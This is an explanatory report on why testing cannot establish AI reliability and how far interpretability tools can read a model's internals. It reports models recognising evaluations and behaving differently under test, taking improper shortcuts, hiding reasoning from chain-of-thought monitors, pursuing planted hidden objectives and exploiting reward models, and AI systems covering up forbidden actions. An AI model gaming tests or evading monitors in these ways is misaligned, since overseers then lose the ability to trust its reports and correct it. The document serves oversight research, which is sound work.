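| Tests, all passed | Highest failure rate the tester can't rule out | Chance that this many tests would reveal a one-in-a-million failure |
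|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 26% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% |

If the system fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would take 4.7 million tests. Even with a failure rate of one in a million, a model that handled 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

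A developer can run a language model three million times, but something has to judge each answer. If the judge detects only a share *s* of the failures, a clean record over *n* tests supports an upper bound of 3/(*s* × *n*) on the failure rate, so missing half the failures doubles the bound. The tests must also be independent, and three million variations on ten scenarios may reveal little more than the ten scenarios would. Strictly speaking, the developer must also restart the count whenever it retrains the model.

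Physical systems reach the limit much sooner. Aviation authorities usually expect a flight-critical system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing can't establish reliability at this level. They also rejected the popular shortcut of having several teams write separate versions of a program and assuming the versions would fail independently. Experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

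Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion about track records in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an observer starts with no idea of a system's failure rate, and so treats all rates as equally likely, then after *t* hours without a failure the chance of another *t* hours without one is one half. At a failure rate *r*, the chance of surviving *t* hours is e^(−*rt*). The observer adds up e^(−2*rt*) over every possible rate, which gives 1/(2*t*), and divides by the same sum for e^(−*rt*), which gives 1/*t*. On this reasoning, a year without a disaster justifies only even odds of another such year. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that good development practice or experience with similar programs could justify much more confidence.

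Knowing how a mechanism works can sometimes justify confidence in it without a long track record. If an engineer can calculate that any one of a lift's ropes would hold the full car, she doesn't need three million journeys to be confident that one broken rope won't drop it. The calculation covers cases that nobody has tried, which is the main thing testing alone can't do, but it is only as good as her understanding of what could go wrong.

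### Passing in the laboratory and failing on the road

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble ordinary use. The best-known case where they didn't is that of Volkswagen's diesel cars. The cars passed the official US emissions tests in a laboratory, where they ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Gregory Thompson and colleagues, 2014) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW was generally within the limit. Both Volkswagens met the standard in the laboratory.

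For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical problems, and it recalled cars for a software update that didn't fix them. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its new models, the company admitted that its software recognised official tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had that software.

Moritz Contag and colleagues later worked out the details in *How They Did It* (2017) by analysing the code that controlled the engines. The software compared the distance a car had covered over time with the pattern of the official tests, and changed how the engine ran if the two didn't match. The researchers then searched about 900 versions of such code and found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years.

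Supporters of outside testing can fairly cite this case. The testers in West Virginia hadn't seen the code, and measuring emissions on the road was enough to show that something was wrong. But the measurement didn't explain why emissions on the road differed from those in the laboratory, so Volkswagen could offer innocent explanations. Code analysis also made it possible to check hundreds of software versions without driving hundreds of cars. The road test worked because exhaust gas is as easy to recognise on a road as in a laboratory, and the law set a limit for it. A tester who wants to compare a language model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use often has no such measure.

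### Models that recognise tests

A language model can behave differently under test even if nobody has written a defeat device into it. It learns from enormous amounts of text and practice, and tests often look different from real requests. Shen points out that an AI system always produces the same output from the same input if its random choices are also fixed. A test identical to real use would therefore show exactly how the system behaves in that use. But testers find it hard to write such tests, and models have become good at noticing how tests differ from real use.

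Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured this ability in 12 models. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model to tell the two kinds apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the area under the curve, the measure the Michigan team used for the sepsis model; guessing would score 0.5. Within each company's closed models, the newest scored highest. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within months Chinese models went from barely recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as well as American models.

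These scores measure what a model can do when somebody asks it directly. They don't measure whether it notices a test unprompted, and its written output is a poor guide to that. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six smaller models with public weights. A simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the models' activations, but at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign that it recognised a test. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model hasn't recognised a test just because its output doesn't mention one. The result doesn't show that the models were concealing anything, since an internal difference between two kinds of text need not affect what a model does.

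Recognition matters to oversight mainly if it changes behaviour, and here the evidence is mixed:

| Study | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Arnesen, six models | Safety tests compared with similar situations in real use | All six did worse in the tests |
| Hsu and Arnesen, separate experiment | The model learned that it was in a test | No significant change |
| Hsu and Arnesen, separate experiment | The model learned what the test measured | A large change, for better if the description was right and for worse if it was wrong |
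| peralice, Claude Fable 5.1 | A line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour | Improper shortcuts fell from 57% to 53% of runs |
| peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 | The same line | Improper shortcuts fell from 34% to 7% of runs |

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), working at OpenAI, found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models behaved better in real use than the tests suggested, the opposite of what happened with Volkswagen. This was apparently because the models often misjudged what a test was for. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a couple of days' work by a pseudonymous researcher, who calls it tentative and added the line to only one task. If the result holds up, newer models may react to tests in ways that slightly older ones didn't. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition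 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work in which models that mentioned a test behaved much the same as usual, and calls recognition of tests "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

Tests of recent models can err in either direction, and nobody knows by how much. Three million tests without a failure put an upper limit on the failure rate in testing, but that limit applies to real use only if the model behaves the same way there. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often referred to being evaluated.

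The obvious remedy is to measure ordinary use, which worked for cars. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found. But developers hold the records of what their models do for users, so auditors depend on their cooperation, and privacy limits what developers can share. This approach also counts failures only after they have affected someone.

### What written reasoning still reveals

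Many models write out their reasoning step by step before answering a difficult question. Anyone who can read that text can judge the reasoning as well as the answer, without access to the weights. This has been one of the best arguments for relying on outside evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended reading the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity might be fragile.

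In March 2026 the outlook was still fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models could do little to shape their written reasoning on request, which made it harder for them to fake. By December the UK's testers were less optimistic. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

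The clearest measurement comes from a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. The testers rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. Earlier models could solve problems rated at up to about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

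The institute tested what models can do under instruction, and 凤凰网 notes that the institute gives no figures for how often models hide their reasons in ordinary use, so the results don't show that they do so routinely. But the results do make a clean record of reasoning weaker evidence that a model isn't doing something harmful, because the absence of a trace means much less if a model can do the necessary reasoning without writing it out. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that would take long reasoning or be hard to hide.

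The decline may be a side effect of making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models do more without written reasoning when their first stage of training makes them better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Wang and colleagues call their measures imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through what they write. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects more evidence for this link and asks every leading developer to publish its figures.

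Developers may be able to slow the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less informative, and the reasoning improved in all three. These were experimental models made for the purpose, so it isn't known whether the method would work on a leading model, or whether a company would accept any loss of performance.

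Outsiders also see less of this text than developers do. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a catalogue of what companies offer, OpenAI's customers receive summaries of the reasoning instead of the original, and some of Anthropic's models omit it by default. An auditor with ordinary customer access would be checking a summary that a model may have written.

### Which risks can outsiders rule out?

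Outside evidence works best for failures that are fairly common, easy to recognise and tolerable while testers count them. Hospitals could have used it to judge the Epic sepsis model, and an agency could use it to check whether a model treats two districts differently. A few thousand cases are enough for either task, and understanding the model's internals would help mainly with repairs.

Outside testing can also work where no later event reveals an error, but it takes more work. If a language model summarises families' files for caseworkers, experienced staff can read a random sample of the files and look for omissions in the summaries. If they find no serious omissions in 300 files, the rate of such omissions is probably below about 1%. This requires people who can still do the task themselves, and the sample has to come from real files, because a model might treat invented ones differently.

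Tests could settle even the question of deception if they showed that a model lacks the abilities deception requires. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* sets tasks that measure whether a model can work out its own circumstances and reason about getting around oversight. A model that fails these tasks very likely couldn't carry out a deceptive plan in real use, whatever its tendencies. Google DeepMind made this case for the Gemini models of the time. This form of argument is sound if the model performs as well as it can in the tests, but it applies to fewer models as their abilities grow, and the scores in *EvalDetectBench* suggest that one of the relevant abilities is growing.

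Testers can't run enough realistic cases to rule out rare disasters, and a good track record supports only modest confidence about the future. Testing also can't rule out harmful behaviour that a model might show only when it isn't being tested, because more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal it. Developers already act as though tests alone are insufficient. Anthropic, for example, combined simulated scenarios with outside testing, monitoring of early use and interpretability research to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 had no dangerous hidden goals, an argument that METR (2026) reviewed.

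An institution facing such a risk can limit what the system is able to do, so that people can recover from its worst failure. Lift makers do this with brakes that grip the rails if the car falls too fast, whatever the cause. If the system must be powerful enough to do serious harm, somebody needs evidence about it that doesn't come from watching it behave.

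## How much of a model's internals can specialists read today?

As of December 2026, specialists can detect particular concepts in a model's activations, trace parts of some short calculations, and translate activations into rough English. Nobody can explain in general how a leading model produces its answers, and researchers disagree about whether anyone ever will.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, often thousands of them, which every layer reads and adds to. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Neurons inside each layer calculate much of what is added. Most of the methods below read the residual stream at one layer.

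### Probes

A probe takes in the activations for a token and gives out a single score, which answers one question, such as whether the user wants help with a crime. The score is

*w* · *a* + *b*,

where *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the probe's own list of weights and *b* is a constant. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. Suppose there are only three activations, (2, −1, 3), the probe's weights are (0.5, 1, 0.8) and *b* is −1.5. The score is 1 − 1 + 2.4 − 1.5 = 0.9, which is above zero, so the probe flags the request. A request with activations (1, 0.5, 0.5) scores −0.1 and passes.

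To find *w* and *b*, researchers collect examples that people have labelled, record the activations for each, and use a standard statistical procedure to choose the values that best separate the two groups. The finished probe takes so little computation that a developer can run it on every conversation.

A probe may detect something that merely accompanies its target. For example, a probe trained to detect criminal requests may have learned to detect rudeness if the criminal requests in its training examples were all rude. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found this kind of fault in probes that seemed to show whether a model represented a statement as true. The probes did badly on statements containing the word "not".

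Even an accurate probe raises many false alarms when its target is rare. If 100 conversations in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the rest, it flags 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Somebody then has to read them all, which is hard to do well when so few are harmful.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can detect only the concepts that researchers choose to look for. To find out what else a model represents, researchers first examined neurons one at a time. Some were easy to interpret, but most seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Most of the field came to accept *superposition* as the explanation. As Amodei describes it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread over several of them.

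For example, two neurons could represent dogs as (1, 0), ships as (−0.5, 0.87) and taxes as (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron is active for all three, so its value alone doesn't identify the concept. But the patterns point in different directions, so anyone who knew them could tell which concept was present, as long as the concepts rarely occurred together.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover these patterns without being told what they are. It takes in the activations *a* and converts them into a much longer list of numbers *f*, called features, nearly all of which are zero. It then tries to rebuild the activations from the features. Training minimises

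‖*a* − *â*‖² + *λ* × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …),

where *â* is the rebuilt version. The first term measures how badly the rebuilding went. The second penalises the use of many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between them. A person or another language model then looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and gives it a label.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei mentions one for "genres of music that express discontent". When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought the bridge into unrelated conversations. But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

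The rebuilt activations also leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the loss by measuring how well a model predicts text when it has to use them. With one autoencoder at one layer, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. A readable label also doesn't prove that a feature reflects something the model learned. Thomas Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, produced features that scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models.

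### Circuit tracing

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. Circuit tracing estimates this for a single prompt and the model's answer. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of features, then estimate how much each feature contributed to the next. They show the results in an "attribution graph", a diagram of features joined by arrows.

When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has an arrow from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

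The same work illustrates why a model's own explanation can't replace examining its internals. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two paths at once, one that estimated the size of the answer and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it did the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one, which it hadn't used.

Each graph covers only one prompt and describes the substitute model, which may not work the way the original does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, a person could need several hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and an agent that works for a day produces far more text than that.

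### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a quicker method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It takes the activations for one token at one layer and returns a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model say, either next or later.

To build it, researchers measure how a tiny change in the activations at a layer would alter the activations at the last layer, for the same token and all later ones. They average these effects over a thousand prompts to get a single table of numbers, *J*. To read a list of activations *h*, they calculate

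word scores = *U* × norm(*J* × *h*),

where "norm" is a rescaling step and *U* is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into scores for each word. The averaging is meant to pick out what the model is generally disposed to say, and to remove whatever is peculiar to one prompt. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and so treats the middle layers as if they used the same code as the last one.

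When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The lens used to read the model's internals produced words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the reply. Readings like these could help an overseer when a model doesn't write out its work.

The basic lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. It also misses any processing that isn't available for the model to put into words. *J-Space*, an explainer on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of another language. When asked a question that depended on the language, Claude answered "Victor Hugo", as if the passage were French, but it still continued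 the passage in good Spanish. The model apparently used the same fact in two ways, and the lens had detected only one.

Outsiders have had mixed results. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two small models that OpenAI released in 2019. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of one and 22 of 23 layers of the other. It may work better on much larger models. But Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some of the text used to build the lens corrupts the average with noise, and they published a corrected version that mostly discards that noise. An auditor who used the lens in July would have had a less reliable tool than one who used it in October.

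### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder turns a model's activations into a few paragraphs of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which was developed at Anthropic and uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, converts the activations into text. The other, the reconstructor, predicts the original activations from that text alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the prediction is close to the original.

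With no preparation the verbalizer writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that the model was reading. They then measure success as the *fraction of variance explained*:

1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error from always guessing the average activation).

A score of 0 means the text was no help, and 1 means the reconstructor recovered the activations exactly. The summaries score about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raises this to 0.6 to 0.8. Even at 0.8, a fifth of the variation is missing, and the score doesn't measure whether that fifth matters.

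The texts are easy to read, so readers may trust them too much. Training rewards a text for helping the reconstructor, whether or not the text is true. Given a passage about a Korean dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king or a book that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its broad themes were right more often than its details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the passage, because nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true.

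*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that readers of a verbalizer's text can't tell which part of the activation led to which sentence, and that the verbalizer may invent the reasoning a monitor is supposed to detect. This objection is fair if one text is treated as proof, but weaker if researchers use the texts to get ideas that they then test in other ways, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend.

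| Method | What it takes in | What it gives out | A common way to be misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, and labelled examples to learn from | One score for one question | It detects something that usually accompanies the target |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | A list of active features, which somebody labels | It leaves out much of what the model represents |
| Circuit tracing | One prompt and its answer | A diagram of features influencing one another | It describes a substitute for the model, on one prompt |
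| Jacobian lens | Activations for one token at one layer | A ranked list of words | It misses what the model uses but isn't disposed to say |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations for one token at one layer | A few paragraphs of English | It makes up plausible details |

### Readings and mechanisms

Detecting a concept in a model doesn't show how the model computes with it. In an online comment on the Jacobian lens, Golden distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithm, and puts the lens in the first group. Probes and both kinds of autoencoder also find variables. Only circuit tracing tries to recover the algorithm, and it recovers only fragments.

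Researchers have complete or nearly complete accounts of some tiny networks. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues, provides one for a single-layer network whose only task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. The network had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle and to add numbers by combining their rotations, much as adding hours works on a clock. The researchers could point to the weights that did this. When they removed what their account treated as irrelevant, the network's answers didn't get worse.

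An account like that lets someone predict what the network will do with numbers it wasn't trained on. No one has anything comparable for a model that writes legal letters. A partial reading can still be useful, just as a thermometer is useful to a doctor who doesn't yet know the cause of a fever. But a clean reading doesn't rule out every problem in a model, just as a normal temperature doesn't rule out every illness.

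### How researchers check a reading

Specialists usually check a reading of a model's internals by changing the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as the reading predicts. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, it got 48.1% right, about what guessing would achieve. They traced the drop to a feature associated with refusal, which seemed to keep the model from attending to the correct answer. Turning down that one feature raised accuracy to 93%, so the feature explains most of the drop.

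Interventions on a model's activations can succeed even when the interpretation they are meant to test is wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6, partway through a rhyming couplet, already represented "rabbit" as its final word. They edited the verbalizer's text to say "mouse", converted the original and edited text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. But adding a representation of "mouse" might make a model say "mouse" whether or not it had been planning anything.

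Their next experiment avoided this problem. They asked the model for an odd number, but its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text, without mentioning odd numbers. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is better evidence that the text had captured something the model was using.

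Researchers can measure how often a method misses a flaw by training a model to have a secret one and seeing whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it. Amodei describes an exercise in which several teams found the flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools. Anthropic also tried the Jacobian lens on a model trained to write malicious code, and the words the lens produced included "secretly" and "trick".

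Flaws that researchers plant may be unusually easy to find. Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues reported in 2025 that brief training on a narrow subject leaves obvious traces in a model's activations, even when the model is reading unrelated text. A flaw that developed gradually over months of ordinary training might not leave such obvious traces, so the tools would probably do worse on real flaws than on planted ones.

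Sometimes nobody can know the right answer, such as when researchers ask whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. They can then only check whether the readings vary as they should. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of recognition more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that the readings showed recognition on 26% of problems in one well-known coding test. The readings showed it in only two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests.

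Researchers can also compare the results of two methods. They once rigged a calculator to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 had outweighed those for numbers ending in 92.

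These checks apply to a particular model at a particular time, and developers could unintentionally undermine them. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that if a developer rewarded a model for harmless-looking readings, training might teach it to produce such readings while behaving as before. Rewarding a model for harmless-looking probe results would carry the same risk.

### Why the laboratories lowered their aims

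In April 2025 Amodei wrote that researchers were on the right track to a reliable "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a good chance of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said he would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He considered this urgent because he expected extremely capable AI as early as 2026 or 2027, and thought it basically unacceptable for humanity to know nothing about how such systems worked.

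Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, was already less hopeful. That July he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead, and that he now thought interpretability had a high chance of being a "medium big deal". On 1 December Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from reverse-engineering whole models to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results.

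The team gave practical reasons. Most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", according to a passage quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026). Those behaviours involve large models that act in complicated settings and write out long reasoning, whereas most of the field's successes had come from short prompts. Sparse autoencoders had also disappointed the team, which reported in March 2025 that ordinary probes were better at recognising harmful requests. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited work at Anthropic in which a simple difference between two sets of activations did better than more complicated methods. The team now recommends "method minimalism", which means trying the simplest tools first, including asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail.

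*The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes this policy, arguing that if researchers must always beat simple methods on a measurable task, the work that survives will be whatever improves the measurement, whether or not anyone understands the model better. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, defends the original aim on the grounds that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. It also points to progress in finding circuits that are both simple and faithful to the network.

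Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift a year after Google DeepMind. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of neural networks, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative, which makes monitoring activations more urgent. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

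The two teams reached much the same conclusion, but for partly different reasons. Google DeepMind's announcement emphasised the weakness of the tools. Lindsey also admits that a complete account of a model has proved difficult, but puts more weight on the urgent need for tools. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Unless that changes very soon, Anthropic won't have reached its goal by the start of 2027, though it has about twelve months left if Amodei meant the end of that year.

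### Are neural networks more legible than people thought?

Some critics think the original aim was a mistake. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare language models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, which people rarely understand by adding up their smallest parts. They also doubt that anyone could explain the workings of such a large model briefly enough for a person to follow. They would start instead from large-scale patterns of activation, an approach Hendrycks helped develop.

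Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) makes the narrower claim that present methods always leave part of the activations unexplained, so researchers who find no sign of deception can't tell whether it is absent or in the part they missed. He doesn't think testing models from the outside is reliable enough either, so he would use interpretability as one safeguard among several. His argument is harder to answer than Hendrycks and Hiscott's because it doesn't depend on predicting what science will never achieve.

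In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire and one of the first people to study individual neurons, argued that the field had become too pessimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he writes that researchers gave up on neurons because they misread the early evidence. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars, which seemed to show that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape found in both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's report.

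Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several functions developed them from a single one. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to random things.

His estimates are much higher than older ones. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with public weights, he counts the positive and negative halves of each neuron's range separately and calls them poles. Roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He calls the audits preliminary and says the figures depend on what counts as one job.

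#### What later studies found

In one test from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire technical paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons at each step, about 8%. The model's error in predicting text rose by just 2.9%. If so few neurons matter at a time, a person might be able to follow them.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9% fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token. Bigger models may be tidier in proportion and still harder for a person to follow. A rise of 2.9% may also hide a larger loss of ability than it seems to, for the reason Bushnaq gave about autoencoders.

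Some independent evidence supports Cammarata. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking and one about the Gospels. In both cases it was adding the name "John", first for a program called John the Ripper and then for the evangelist. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, Shone and Dunlap report in *Part 2* that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did.

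Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack concepts together in the residual stream, where space is limited, but not in the neurons, where packing would cause too much interference. If so, both sides could be partly right, because neurons could be as legible as Cammarata believes, while methods for reading the residual stream would still have to separate the concepts packed there.

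#### How much would it change?

Other researchers were less impressed. According to the summary of MIT Technology Review's report, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

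Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% probably measure different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose job a person can name. Hilton's figure is about how the whole model works, and it is hard to know how anyone would calculate it. Naming every neuron's job would still leave most of that unexplained. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so even if only 3% of their poles remained mysterious, that would be nearly 100,000 poles. The model's behaviour also depends on how all the neurons combine, and combinations can matter a great deal, as they did in the 737 MAX.

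It is also unclear how far the results extend. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on models with unpublished designs. It adds that interpretability was partly meant to predict what models would do in new situations, where labels based on familiar text may not fit. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI was interested enough to discuss buying Goodfire or working with it, which gives Goodfire a financial stake in this debate.

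Cammarata has made a good case that researchers dismissed neurons too early. But he hasn't yet answered Nanda's argument about deception, because an overseer who understands 97% of the neurons still can't say what the other 3% contribute.

### What a specialist can truthfully claim

In December 2026, "a specialist who understands the internals" can mean someone who can use a model's activations to answer narrow questions and say how far to trust the answers. No one knows how a leading model works the way an engineer knows how a lift works.

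If a regulator asks whether a model recognises safety tests, a specialist with white-box access could train a probe on records of tests and real use, read the activations with a lens or a verbalizer, and look for recurring themes. She could then suppress whatever seemed to represent recognition and see whether the model behaved differently. If it did, she could tell the regulator that the model's good conduct in those tests partly depended on recognising them. This is valuable evidence that reading the model's output might never have revealed.

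A specialist today couldn't certify that a model has no hidden aims, list everything it can do, or predict from its weights how it will act in a situation unlike any she has examined. Her results also might not carry over to the next version of the model, since retraining may change what the activations mean.

A specialist's skill lies as much in doubting her tools as in using them. If she reports no sign of deception, the regulator should ask how often she has found deliberately planted deception with the same tools. If she had found it in 8 out of 10 models, for example, the regulator would know that she can miss deception, and that she may miss more of it when nobody has planted it.

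## What do specialists find when they can look inside?

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to discover it. Three succeeded. People who want auditors to have deeper access often cite this experiment, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. But the successful teams had the training data as well as the model's weights, so the result doesn't show how much access to the internals helped. Later experiments vary the access more carefully, and their results are less favorable to the tools for reading activations.

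### The auditing game

The hidden objective concerned a common way of tuning language models. People rate some of a model's replies, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The language model is then trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Reward models can have unintended biases, such as a preference for long replies, and a language model that exploited them would get high scores without serving its users.

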